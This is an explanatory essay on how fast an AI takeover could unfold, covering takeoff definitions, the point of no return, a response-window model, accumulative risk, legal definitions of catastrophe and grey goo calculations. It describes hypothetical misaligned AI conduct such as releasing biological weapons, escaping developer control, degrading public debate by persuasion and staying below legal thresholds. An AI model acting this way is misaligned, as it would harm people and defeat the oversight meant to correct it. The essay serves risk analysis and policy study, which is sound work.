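# The speed of an AI catastrophe: rapid takeover compared with gradual conquest

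## What "fast" and "slow" mean in an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical process in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. These systems would be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. Many writers also assume a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers disagree about how long a takeover would last, with scenarios ranging from hours to decades. Some of this disagreement is about machines and politics, but a good deal of it arises because people use "fast" and "slow" to mean several different things.

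Grey goo is the fast extreme. It is a hypothetical mass of self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that consumes living matter to make more of itself. Because each new machine makes more machines, in the classic picture the mass strips the planet of life within days, before any government has worked out what is happening.

Nazi Germany conquered at the pace of armies and diplomacy. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, annexed Austria in March 1938 and invaded Poland in September 1939. The territory he controlled was largest in late 1942, almost ten years after he took office. Other governments could watch most of this happen, but tens of millions of people still died.

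### Four speeds that come apart

A takeover involves at least four processes, which can move at different speeds. First, AI capability grows from roughly human level to far beyond it, which writers call takeoff. Second, AI systems carry out a campaign to gain control, which is the takeover itself. Third, people die or lose what they have, at a rate that may peak long after the contest for power is over. Fourth, people notice the danger, argue about it, and act or fail to act. With grey goo, the campaign and the deaths are the same event, because the machines take over by consuming living things. They were separate in the German conquest of Poland, where the army overran the country in about five weeks, whereas the occupiers went on murdering people there for more than five years.

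Takeoff and takeover can also differ in speed. AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a quick takeoff followed by a slower takeover. In the ending where the United States and China race each other, an AI that can do the job of the best human coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. The mass killing comes only in mid-2030, two and a half years after superintelligence, which is more than three times the length of the takeoff. According to a passage quoted in the critical essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the ruling AI has by then spent about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities because it considers the remaining humans too much of an impediment.

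Now suppose the reverse: AI improves steadily for thirty years, while governments and firms put it in charge of power grids, ports, police drones and most of the army. Then, in the middle of a war, the systems stop obeying and take over within a week. The slow takeoff makes this fast takeover easier, because nobody would give a brand-new system control of the power grid.

How fast humans can respond is the speed that discussions most often leave implicit. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* makes it central. It argues that people need time to make choices that are better than random, because they have to notice a problem while it is small, understand it, and change course. AI could shorten that time by acting faster than the people it replaces, arriving in new versions faster than earlier technologies did, yielding new weapons quickly, or changing society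 quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, expects AI that can stand in for human researchers to compress decades of technological development into years or months. Parliaments and treaty conferences would not automatically speed up to match. AI Impacts also lists a counterargument, that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. That counterargument works only if the people responding have AI they can trust, which is in doubt when the danger is misaligned AI.

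### Measuring takeoff by the clock and by the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures the time between a machine of roughly human level and one far beyond humanity's combined intellect. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The classification is meant to show what people could do in each case. A slow takeoff would let governments react and let engineers test each more powerful system before building the next. In a fast one, Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and humanity would have to rely on preparations made beforehand. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, reports that he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible,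 but finds his argument unconvincing.

Other writers define the terms differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. The textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls a takeoff fast if it takes days or even hours, and slow if improvement is gradual over months or years. Because the definitions differ, the nine months of AI 2027 are moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and slow for CeSIA.

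Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If a one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. He argues that a slow takeoff is more likely, because someone will build a slightly worse version of a very capable AI before anyone builds the very capable one, and the slightly worse version will already transform the world.

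Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate, so a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be the fastest economic change in history. History offers some support for expecting slower growth to come first. AI Impacts looked for occasions when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by that standard.

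However, the test can classify a takeoff as fast even when progress is smooth. A comment in the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI does the same work as people, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which with a little human growth also doubled the economy, so the takeoff just passes as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. Over the preceding four years the economy grew by only about half, plus any growth in human output, so the test classifies this takeoff as fast.

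CeSIA distinguishes a takeoff's smoothness from its duration, since a quick takeoff may follow a predictable curve and a long one may contain sudden jumps. The title of the LessWrong post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* is a criticism of confusing the two. The usual example is the economist Robin Hanson. Matthew Barnett recounts in the survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that people classify Hanson as "slow" because he denied that a single AI project would outrun the rest of the world. Yet Hanson also argued that AI could make the economy double in a matter of months.

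### When the outcome is out of reach

These definitions of takeoff don't cover who ends up in control. Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for a lead in power large enough to dominate the world. A fast takeoff is one way to get a DSA, because rivals might be unable to catch a project that is only a few weeks ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that a soft takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, could also produce one. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo concedes that a key argument in his original post was flawed and offers an improved version, so the case is weaker than it first looked but still viable.

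An AI could do enormous harm without being powerful enough to take over. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with that much power might strike too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Estimating when an AI might cause a catastrophe is therefore different from estimating when one might take over.

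Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the time people have to act depends on the point of no return rather than on either date. After that point, people can no longer prevent the outcome, even if the harm has not yet happened. In Kokotajlo's clearest example, an AI more capable than any human is still locked in its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger, so they will deploy misaligned AIs. Kokotajlo writes, "Even if it takes years to actually conquer the world, it's already game over." In another example, the AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. An observer counting robots or territory would see nothing wrong in either case. An observer watching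 the economy might also miss it, since Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return may come years before world output doubles within a four-year period.

Kokotajlo admits that the point of no return may not be a single moment. People might lose their influence on the future gradually, over several years, and the loss might already have begun. "Point" is then a simplification for the period when prevention goes from difficult to hopeless. It is still a more useful date than the day of visible conquest, because it is the deadline for any countermeasure to work.

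### The response window

The response window is the time people have to respond, from the first recognised sign of danger to the point of no return. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the term "slow takeoff" proposes two similar markers for AI, the moment when senior officials realise what is coming and the moment when AI systems capable of takeover first exist.

A simple model shows what the length of the window depends on. Let a hostile power hold some share of the world's resources, and let that share double every D (the doubling time). People notice the power when its share is s. It becomes unstoppable when its share is u. After a time t its share is s × 2^(t/D), and setting this equal to u and solving for t gives

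window = D × log₂(u/s)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between being noticed and being unstoppable. If s = 0.1% and u = 50%, the share has to grow 500-fold, which is about nine doublings. If people notice only at 10%, it has to grow fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Window if noticed at 0.1% | Window if noticed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
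| 1 month | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| 1 year | 9 years | 2.3 years |

A doubling time of 100 seconds is the kind of figure used in grey goo scenarios, such as Robert Freitas's calculations, while a year is closer to how fast states grow. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured s or u for an AI takeover, and half the world's resources is only a convenient threshold for "unstoppable".

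The two ways of gaining time are very unequal. Halving the speed of growth doubles the window, whatever the other numbers are, while detecting the AI at half the share adds only one doubling time. Detecting it at 0.1% instead of 10%, a hundredfold improvement, adds 6.6 doublings, which is more than six years against a power that doubles yearly but eleven minutes against one that doubles every 100 seconds. Good monitoring therefore helps a great deal against a slow opponent and hardly at all against a fast one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Stretching the takeoff in this way would give more time before a takeover could start, but it would not by itself lengthen D once a hostile AI was loose.

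The formula assumes steady growth, but growth may speed up or slow down. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, nine doublings take just under two years. Crowding slows the growth of the hostile power's share, because a share cannot pass 100% and rivals hold on to what is left. If the ratio of the hostile power's resources to everyone else's doubles every D, the window from 0.1% is ten doublings instead of nine, and from 10% it is 3.2 instead of 2.3.

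The model also assumes no surprise attack. If a hostile power could win by surprise once it held 1% of the world's resources, detecting it at 0.1% would leave 3.3 doublings in which to respond. Detecting it at 10% would leave none, and the formula correctly gives a negative number because the point of no return came before detection. Finally, the model assumes that the hostile power does nothing to hinder the people organising against it. This assumption fails completely in Kokotajlo's persuasion example, where the AI ruins the response while holding hardly any resources.

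Defenders can't use the whole window, because they need time to notice the threat and organize. AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car, which travels some distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not be enough. Suppose states need a year to form a coalition. If the power they face doubles yearly, they can notice it at 10% and still have sixteen months to act once the coalition has formed. If it doubles monthly, they would have to notice it at about 0.01% just to form the coalition in time.

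## Whether a catastrophe has to be sudden: definitions in philosophy, disaster research and law

A takeover that leaves people years to respond may end as badly as one that is over in days, but whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. Philosophers mostly define the worst catastrophes by their outcome and consider speed only when sorting them into kinds. California and New York define catastrophic risk from AI by the harm caused by "a single incident", which leaves out much of what a slow takeover would involve. The European Union's code for advanced AI models does not require a single incident.

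### Outcomes and events in philosophy

A slow disaster can meet the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) as easily as a fast one. Bostrom measured risks by scope (how many people are in danger), intensity (how badly each would suffer) and probability, and defined existential risks as those with global scope and terminal intensity. The bad outcome of such a risk would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

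Bostrom divides existential risks into four categories, two of them defined partly by speed. A bang is extinction in a "relatively sudden disaster", whether accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a civilisation with abilities far beyond those of people today. A shriek is a posthumanity that achieves only a small part of what would be desirable, for instance because a badly programmed superintelligence has taken over. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually but irrevocably loses the things people value. Bostrom counts even conquest by hostile aliens as a whimper, because humanity would by then occupy so much space that conquering it would take a long time. The length of a conquest therefore affects its category, but not whether it is an existential disaster.

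Bostrom also uses "sudden" loosely. His list of bangs includes runaway global warming, which would take far longer than grey goo. His stated reason for omitting a gradual loss of human fertility is that it seems too unlikely to end humanity, not that it would be slow. The four categories do leave out one plainly existential case, because a slow extinction before any posthuman civilisation existed would fit neither the bangs nor the whimpers.

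The philosopher Toby Ord comes closer to requiring that a catastrophe be a single event. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition doesn't mention speed, but Ord adds that he means catastrophe in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", not several events that only add up to something bad. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites this passage as evidence that writers on the subject picture existential catastrophes as sudden.

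That reading goes further than Ord's words, because a decisive event can end a slow process. A besieged city may starve for a year before its council signs the surrender, but the signing is still decisive. Ord also describes climate change, one of the threats he compares with nuclear weapons, as gradual and continuous. His sentence does exclude a decline in which no single event settles the outcome. He calls the decisive moment "the point where we failed", which is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return and just as hard to locate in a gradual loss of influence.

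A definition of existential catastrophe has to take account of when the event happens, which is a separate question from how long it takes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers the simplest definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. One fault is that humanity is certain to go extinct eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Extinction in the very distant future, after people had achieved everything they could, would hardly be a catastrophe.

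### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes it through abrupt, large-scale events. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

The accumulative process begins with different AI systems doing limited damage in different places. Some flood the news with convincing fakes, while others put people out of work or make cyberattacks cheaper. Society could survive any of these problems alone, but together they erode its resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and return to normal. A shock that a more resilient society would have absorbed then sets off a cascade of failures, as when one power station drops out of a grid and the extra load knocks out its neighbours.

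An invented example shows how much the erosion matters. Suppose a resilient society has a 1% chance each year of meeting a shock too large for it to absorb. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such shock is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Now suppose shocks of every size stay as frequent as before, but erosion makes the society so fragile that smaller, more common ones can also destroy it, and the yearly chance rises to 10%. The 30-year chance becomes 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

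Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and people no longer trust the information that might calm them. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

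Despite its name, this scenario ends quickly. The erosion takes years, but the collapse might take only weeks or months once the grids fail. A response is possible early on, but the warning signs at that stage look like ordinary social problems, which governments already handle badly and separately.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly trouble in one region can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that failures spread, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The claim that recovery would be impossible is the least supported part of the hypothesis. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh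 agrees that the complexity is real and says it calls for monitoring, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

The two hypotheses lead to different policies. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Neither hypothesis covers gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people and they slowly lose their influence without a collapse.

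### Slow-onset disasters and neglected risks

Disaster researchers have long accepted that disasters can be slow. They distinguish sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes, from slow-onset ones, such as drought, desertification and rising seas. Cooke's *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* describes the model behind much of this work, which breaks a disaster into five parts: hazard (the dangerous process itself), exposure (what lies in its way), vulnerability (how easily it does harm), capacity (people's means of coping) and response (what they do with those means). A drought that kills nobody in a rich country can cause mass death in a poor one, because the outcome depends on more than the hazard.

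In these terms, Kasirzadeh's erosion raises vulnerability and lowers capacity for years before the hazard strikes. The cascade also has a precedent in Normal Accident Theory, which Cooke outlines in the same post. According to this theory, some highly complex systems with tightly linked parts are inherently prone to unpredictable, cascading failures.

A slow disaster such as famine can be defined precisely. On the scale that the United Nations and its partners use, an area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills at least two people in every 10,000 each day. These are rates and shares, so nobody has to identify an incident to apply them. But a disaster may be well under way before it meets such thresholds. About 260,000 people died in Somalia's famine between 2010 and 2012, roughly half of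 them before the UN declared it in July 2011.

Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones to explain why slow risks get so little attention. In Cooke's summary, sexy risks centre on technology and are neat to think about, while unsexy risks are gradual, arise from ordinary behaviour, and are hard to study or explain. People neglect unsexy risks partly because their causes are complex. Gradual decline makes the neglect worse, because people get used to each year's deterioration and judge the next year against it. The "conceit" of the title is an overconfident failure of imagination. In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann adds that people tend to downplay unsexy risks or relabel them as something else, though they may be more urgent.

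Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, a contentious choice when birth rates are falling in most of the world. The account of neglect doesn't depend on that example, but it is conceptual, and experiments are needed to show how badly people notice gradual change. Bostrom suspected that people also underestimate sudden disasters, because they judge scenarios partly by the stories they know, and hardly any film shows humankind going extinct suddenly and without warning. Kuhlemann and Bostrom may both be right, since a good story needs a visible enemy and a fight the heroes can win, and both instant extinction and slow decline lack these.

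### What the laws count as catastrophic

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

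New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds and the same "single incident" wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The version that the legislature first passed, the New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. It linked that harm to a developer's use, storage or release of a model, which left more room to add up harms over time. The final version requires fewer victims, but the harm must come from a single incident.

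Neither law covers harm that accumulates from many sources. If AI systems caused 200 separate accidents a year, each killing 40 people, they would kill 8,000 people a year and 240,000 over 30 years, yet no single accident would reach the threshold. The wording can still cover slow harm, because neither law defines "incident" or limits how long one may last. If an AI helped someone release an engineered virus that took a year to spread, a court could reasonably treat the release and all the deaths as one incident.

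Which harms the laws count matters at least as much. Both count deaths, serious injuries and property damage. An AI that quietly gained control of a country's ministries would cause none of these, even if nobody could ever remove it. Under New York's law, a fall in the value of shares is explicitly not property damage, so a stock market crash alone would not reach the $1 billion threshold.

Both states set a lower threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in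 imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 200 yearly accidents might therefore all produce reports. But the safety frameworks that large developers must publish need only cover catastrophic risks, and the definition of those still requires a single incident. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

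The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not require a minimum number of deaths or a distinct incident. The code lists "high velocity" as a contributing characteristic, along with difficulty of reversal and a tendency to set off other risks. Speed can therefore make a risk more serious, but a slow risk can still qualify as systemic.

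The code's definition of loss of control doesn't require an event either. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and that ability could fade over decades. The code's reporting rules, however, do depend on events. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*.

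The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the broadest and vaguest of these laws. Its definitions, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, describe global catastrophic risk as the risk of "events or incidents" that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and they set no numerical thresholds. The Act limits existential risk to human extinction, so a permanent AI dictatorship over living people would not qualify, though it would under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. The Act's examples of threats include "sudden and severe changes to the climate", which leaves out gradual warming.

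Two phrases in the Act cover slow disasters less fully than their wording suggests. A "catastrophic incident" may have a sustained impact over a prolonged period, but the Act still presupposes a disaster that caused the impact. The Act, in a later section of the U.S. Code, also requires the government to report expert estimates of "cumulative" risk over the next 30 years, meaning the total chance that something happens in that time. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 3% over 30 years, whereas accumulative risk in Kasirzadeh's sense grows because earlier harms make later ones worse. The assessment that Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out for the government under the Act also introduces its subject as risks from "incidents".

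### Three cases

Three cases show how the definitions differ. The first is grey goo that destroys all life in days. The second is Germany's run of conquests from 1938 to 1942 or, for the laws on AI, an identical campaign directed by an AI system. In the third, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems over 30 years, until they can no longer overrule them. There is no massacre or collapse, and people are still alive at the end, but their loss of control is permanent.

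| Definition | Grey goo | Conquests of 1938–1942 | Loss of control over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential | Not existential | Existential by the definition, doubtful as a "single decisive event" |
| Bostrom | Existential (bang) | Not existential ("endurable") | Existential, category unclear |
| Kasirzadeh, decisive | Yes, if a superintelligence causes it | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative | No | No, since recovery followed | No, without a trigger and collapse |
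| Disaster research | Sudden-onset disaster | Usually classed separately, as war | Slow-onset, if it counts as a disaster |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, if the AI acts alone | Yes, through individual attacks | No |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people cannot direct or stop a model |
| US Act of 2022 | Catastrophic and existential | Catastrophic only | Arguably catastrophic, not existential |

Grey goo meets nearly every definition of a catastrophe, but the state laws have a gap. If an AI released the self-replicating machines itself, the act would count as murder. If it only helped a person design them, the AI's developer could argue that they are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the laws might then not cover the deaths of everyone on Earth.

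The German case shows that even an extreme catastrophe need not be existential. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that it could still be terminal for persecuted groups, as the real one was for millions of Jews and others. The real Reich fell in 1945, so it was not an existential catastrophe. Had Germany gone on to conquer the world and made its rule permanent, the same campaign would have been part of one, even though its pace up to 1942 would have been no different and people living then could not have known the outcome.

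A state that judges each incident separately could also recognise a conquest by its battles but miss the steps that came before them. The bombing of Warsaw in September 1939 would pass the threshold of 50 deaths many times over. The German army's entry into Austria in March 1938 might not pass it, because the army met no armed resistance, yet Germany annexed the country.

The definitions differ most on the 30-year case. Bostrom's would include it, probably as a shriek if the AI systems in charge count as a form of posthumanity and as a crunch if they don't. Whether the US Act covers it depends on the term used, because a "global catastrophic risk" requires events or incidents, whereas a "threat" requires only severe consequences. The Act's examples include accidental threats from emerging technologies. The EU code fits best, but it concerns the ability to direct or shut down "a model", and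 people might keep that ability for each model while depending so heavily on all of them that they would never dare to use it.

### Does the definition need an event?

One argument for leaving speed out of the definition is that if an AI takes permanent control, later generations lose the same future whether the takeover took a week or 30 years. A definition that counted only the fast takeover would also be easy to exploit, because an AI that knew the threshold could keep every step below it.

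Speed still has some effect on severity. If eight billion people live normally for 30 years before the loss is complete, they gain up to 240 billion years of life that a sudden extinction would have prevented. For someone who cares mostly about people alive today, the slow version is much less bad. Bostrom and Ord give great weight to everything humanity might still achieve, so for them the difference is small compared with the loss of the whole future. On both views, speed matters because it changes how much people lose, so the definition doesn't need to mention it separately.

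Defenders of an event-based definition can reply that a 72-hour deadline has to start at some moment, and that a court has to know who did what before it imposes a penalty. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario has no obvious defendant. The hackers set off the collapse, but in a sturdier society their attack would have caused only a bad blackout. The makers of the fake media, the employers who automated and the governments that let the world economy split all made the collapse worse, but none of them caused it alone. A definition broad enough to include them all might also include most of the world's problems, and then it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do first.

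This is a strong argument about laws, but a weaker one about what a catastrophe is. Even for laws, it proves less than it seems to, because legislators have dealt with harm that no single incident caused. California's own Labor Code recognises cumulative injuries at work, which build up through repeated strain, alongside injuries from one incident. The famine scale triggers action without anyone having to identify a culprit. Both rely on something measurable instead of an event, and both assign someone to measure it.

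An equivalent for AI might track how many power grids, hospitals and payment systems people could still run if they switched the AI off, and test this regularly by switching it off. A fall below an agreed level would then start a deadline, as an incident does now. Somalia shows why that level should be set well before the loss of control becomes irreversible. The EU code already has the broad definition such a scheme would need, but it sets no common level of lost control at which every company would have to act.

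## How fast self-replicating machines could destroy life: the grey goo calculations

The claim that machines could destroy all life within days goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the word nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that would be hardier than real ones, spread like pollen on the wind, and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to check this claim with numbers. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an environment. Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, treated living matter as the main target because it is about 23% carbon by weight and can be burned for energy, while ordinary rock contains little carbon and hardly any usable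 energy.

### Growth without limits

Freitas first calculates how fast the machines could multiply if nothing held them back. Let M₀ be the mass of the first machine and τ the time a machine needs to build a copy of itself. After a time t the total mass is

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

The first machine weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Freitas puts the mass of all life at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, which contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. The machines' mass therefore has to grow by a factor of 7 × 10³². The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the process takes 76 replication times. With a replication time τ of 100 seconds, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

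The formula assumes that the parts of an unfinished copy start working at once. If each copy has to be complete before it can start replicating, the mass doubles in each replication time, and 109 doublings take about three hours. Starting with a thousand machines instead of one makes little difference, since it saves only ten doublings, or 17 minutes.

No such machine exists, so Freitas estimated the 100 seconds from the number of atoms in a very simple machine and the speed at which it might put them in place. Drexler estimated 1,000 seconds for a more general manufacturing system, which would increase the two hours to 21 hours.

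Fast replication alone is not enough to destroy the biosphere, as bacteria show. The fastest bacteria reproduce in 15 to 20 minutes, and at 20 minutes per doubling, 109 doublings would take only a day and a half. Bacteria have never consumed the biosphere because each species can digest only certain kinds of matter and needs a suitable temperature and acidity. To destroy it, grey goo would have to keep replicating quickly nearly everywhere, using nearly any kind of matter.

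### Distance and scarce elements

The machines also have to reach their food. Freitas assumes that they travel at about the average wind speed, 10 metres per second, so goo from a single starting point would need roughly a month to cover the planet. Goo that started in many places at once would need much less time, about six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced starting points and 40 minutes with a million.

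A machine that needs more of an element than its food contains must take time to collect enough. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur is the scarcest element relative to need, and the shortage could multiply the replication time by up to 41. Two hours would then become three and a half days, close to Drexler's original phrase. Different designs might need less sulphur, so this limit applies more to particular machines than to grey goo in general. Oxygen would not run short, because burning all the world's biomass would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

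### Why waste heat slows the goo

Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas adopts Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly twice the heat from burning a kilogram of petrol. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. In Freitas's model, the extra heat P (in watts) that the goo can release while the surface stays at a temperature T (in kelvins) is

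P = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷

The first term is the heat the Earth radiates, and the second is the sunlight it absorbs. Without goo, P is zero and the temperature is 281 K, or 8°C. The real Earth is warmer because of the greenhouse effect, which the model leaves out.

Freitas assumes that climate scientists would immediately notice warming once it reached about 4°C. At 285 K, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ watts for that much warming, some 500 times the power that humanity uses. Building machines with the same total mass as all life on Earth would release 5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 100 MJ/kg, or 5 × 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, that takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

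Freitas's derivation of this figure has a small inconsistency. His table gives 20 months for the last doubling alone, and by his rule the whole heat-limited phase lasts twice as long as the last doubling, which would make it 40 months. But the table attributes the heat from building all the machines to the last doubling, which builds only half of them. With that corrected, the whole phase does take about 20 months. The same correction shortens another of his examples, in which the surface warms to 27°C, from seven months to about four.

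The next table applies the formula to three temperatures and three levels of efficiency.

| Surface temperature | Extra heat | Time at 100 MJ/kg | Time at 10 MJ/kg | Time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 1 × 10¹⁶ W | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 5 × 10¹⁶ W | 4 months | 11 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 4 × 10¹⁷ W | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. He considered 100 MJ/kg the most likely figure for machines able to digest every kind of living thing.

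Once the goo reaches the heat limit, it no longer grows exponentially. Its total heat output can't rise any further, so each time the number of machines doubles, each machine must work half as fast, and the next doubling takes about twice as long. In the 27°C example, the goo reaches the limit when it has converted only 0.001% of the world's biomass and still has 17 doublings to go.

Freitas concludes that goo cannot be both fast and hidden. Goo that consumed the biosphere in less than 20 months would warm the planet more than slower goo, so people would detect it sooner. Goo slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years, during which people could find it by sampling soil, water and air. Very slow goo would also have to consume biomass faster than plants regrow. Freitas estimates that the minimum rate is somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year. He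 recommends using satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface continuously for unexplained infrared hot spots.

In the same paper, Freitas considers a case that leaves much less time, in which airborne machines called "grey dust" live on sunlight and the carbon in the air. Starting from one machine, they would block out the sun in about two days if they could spread without delay. Instruments of the time could detect a 1% loss of sunlight, but total darkness would follow 3.5 hours later. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might find the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, a millionfold improvement that would extend the warning only to about 14 hours.

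### Finney's objection

The programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney replied within weeks on a mailing list for futurists. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) praised the calculations but thought the reassuring conclusion didn't follow from them. The 20-month figure applies only to goo that replicates slowly to avoid detection. He considered this scenario absurd because people would notice the loss of New York regardless of temperature readings.

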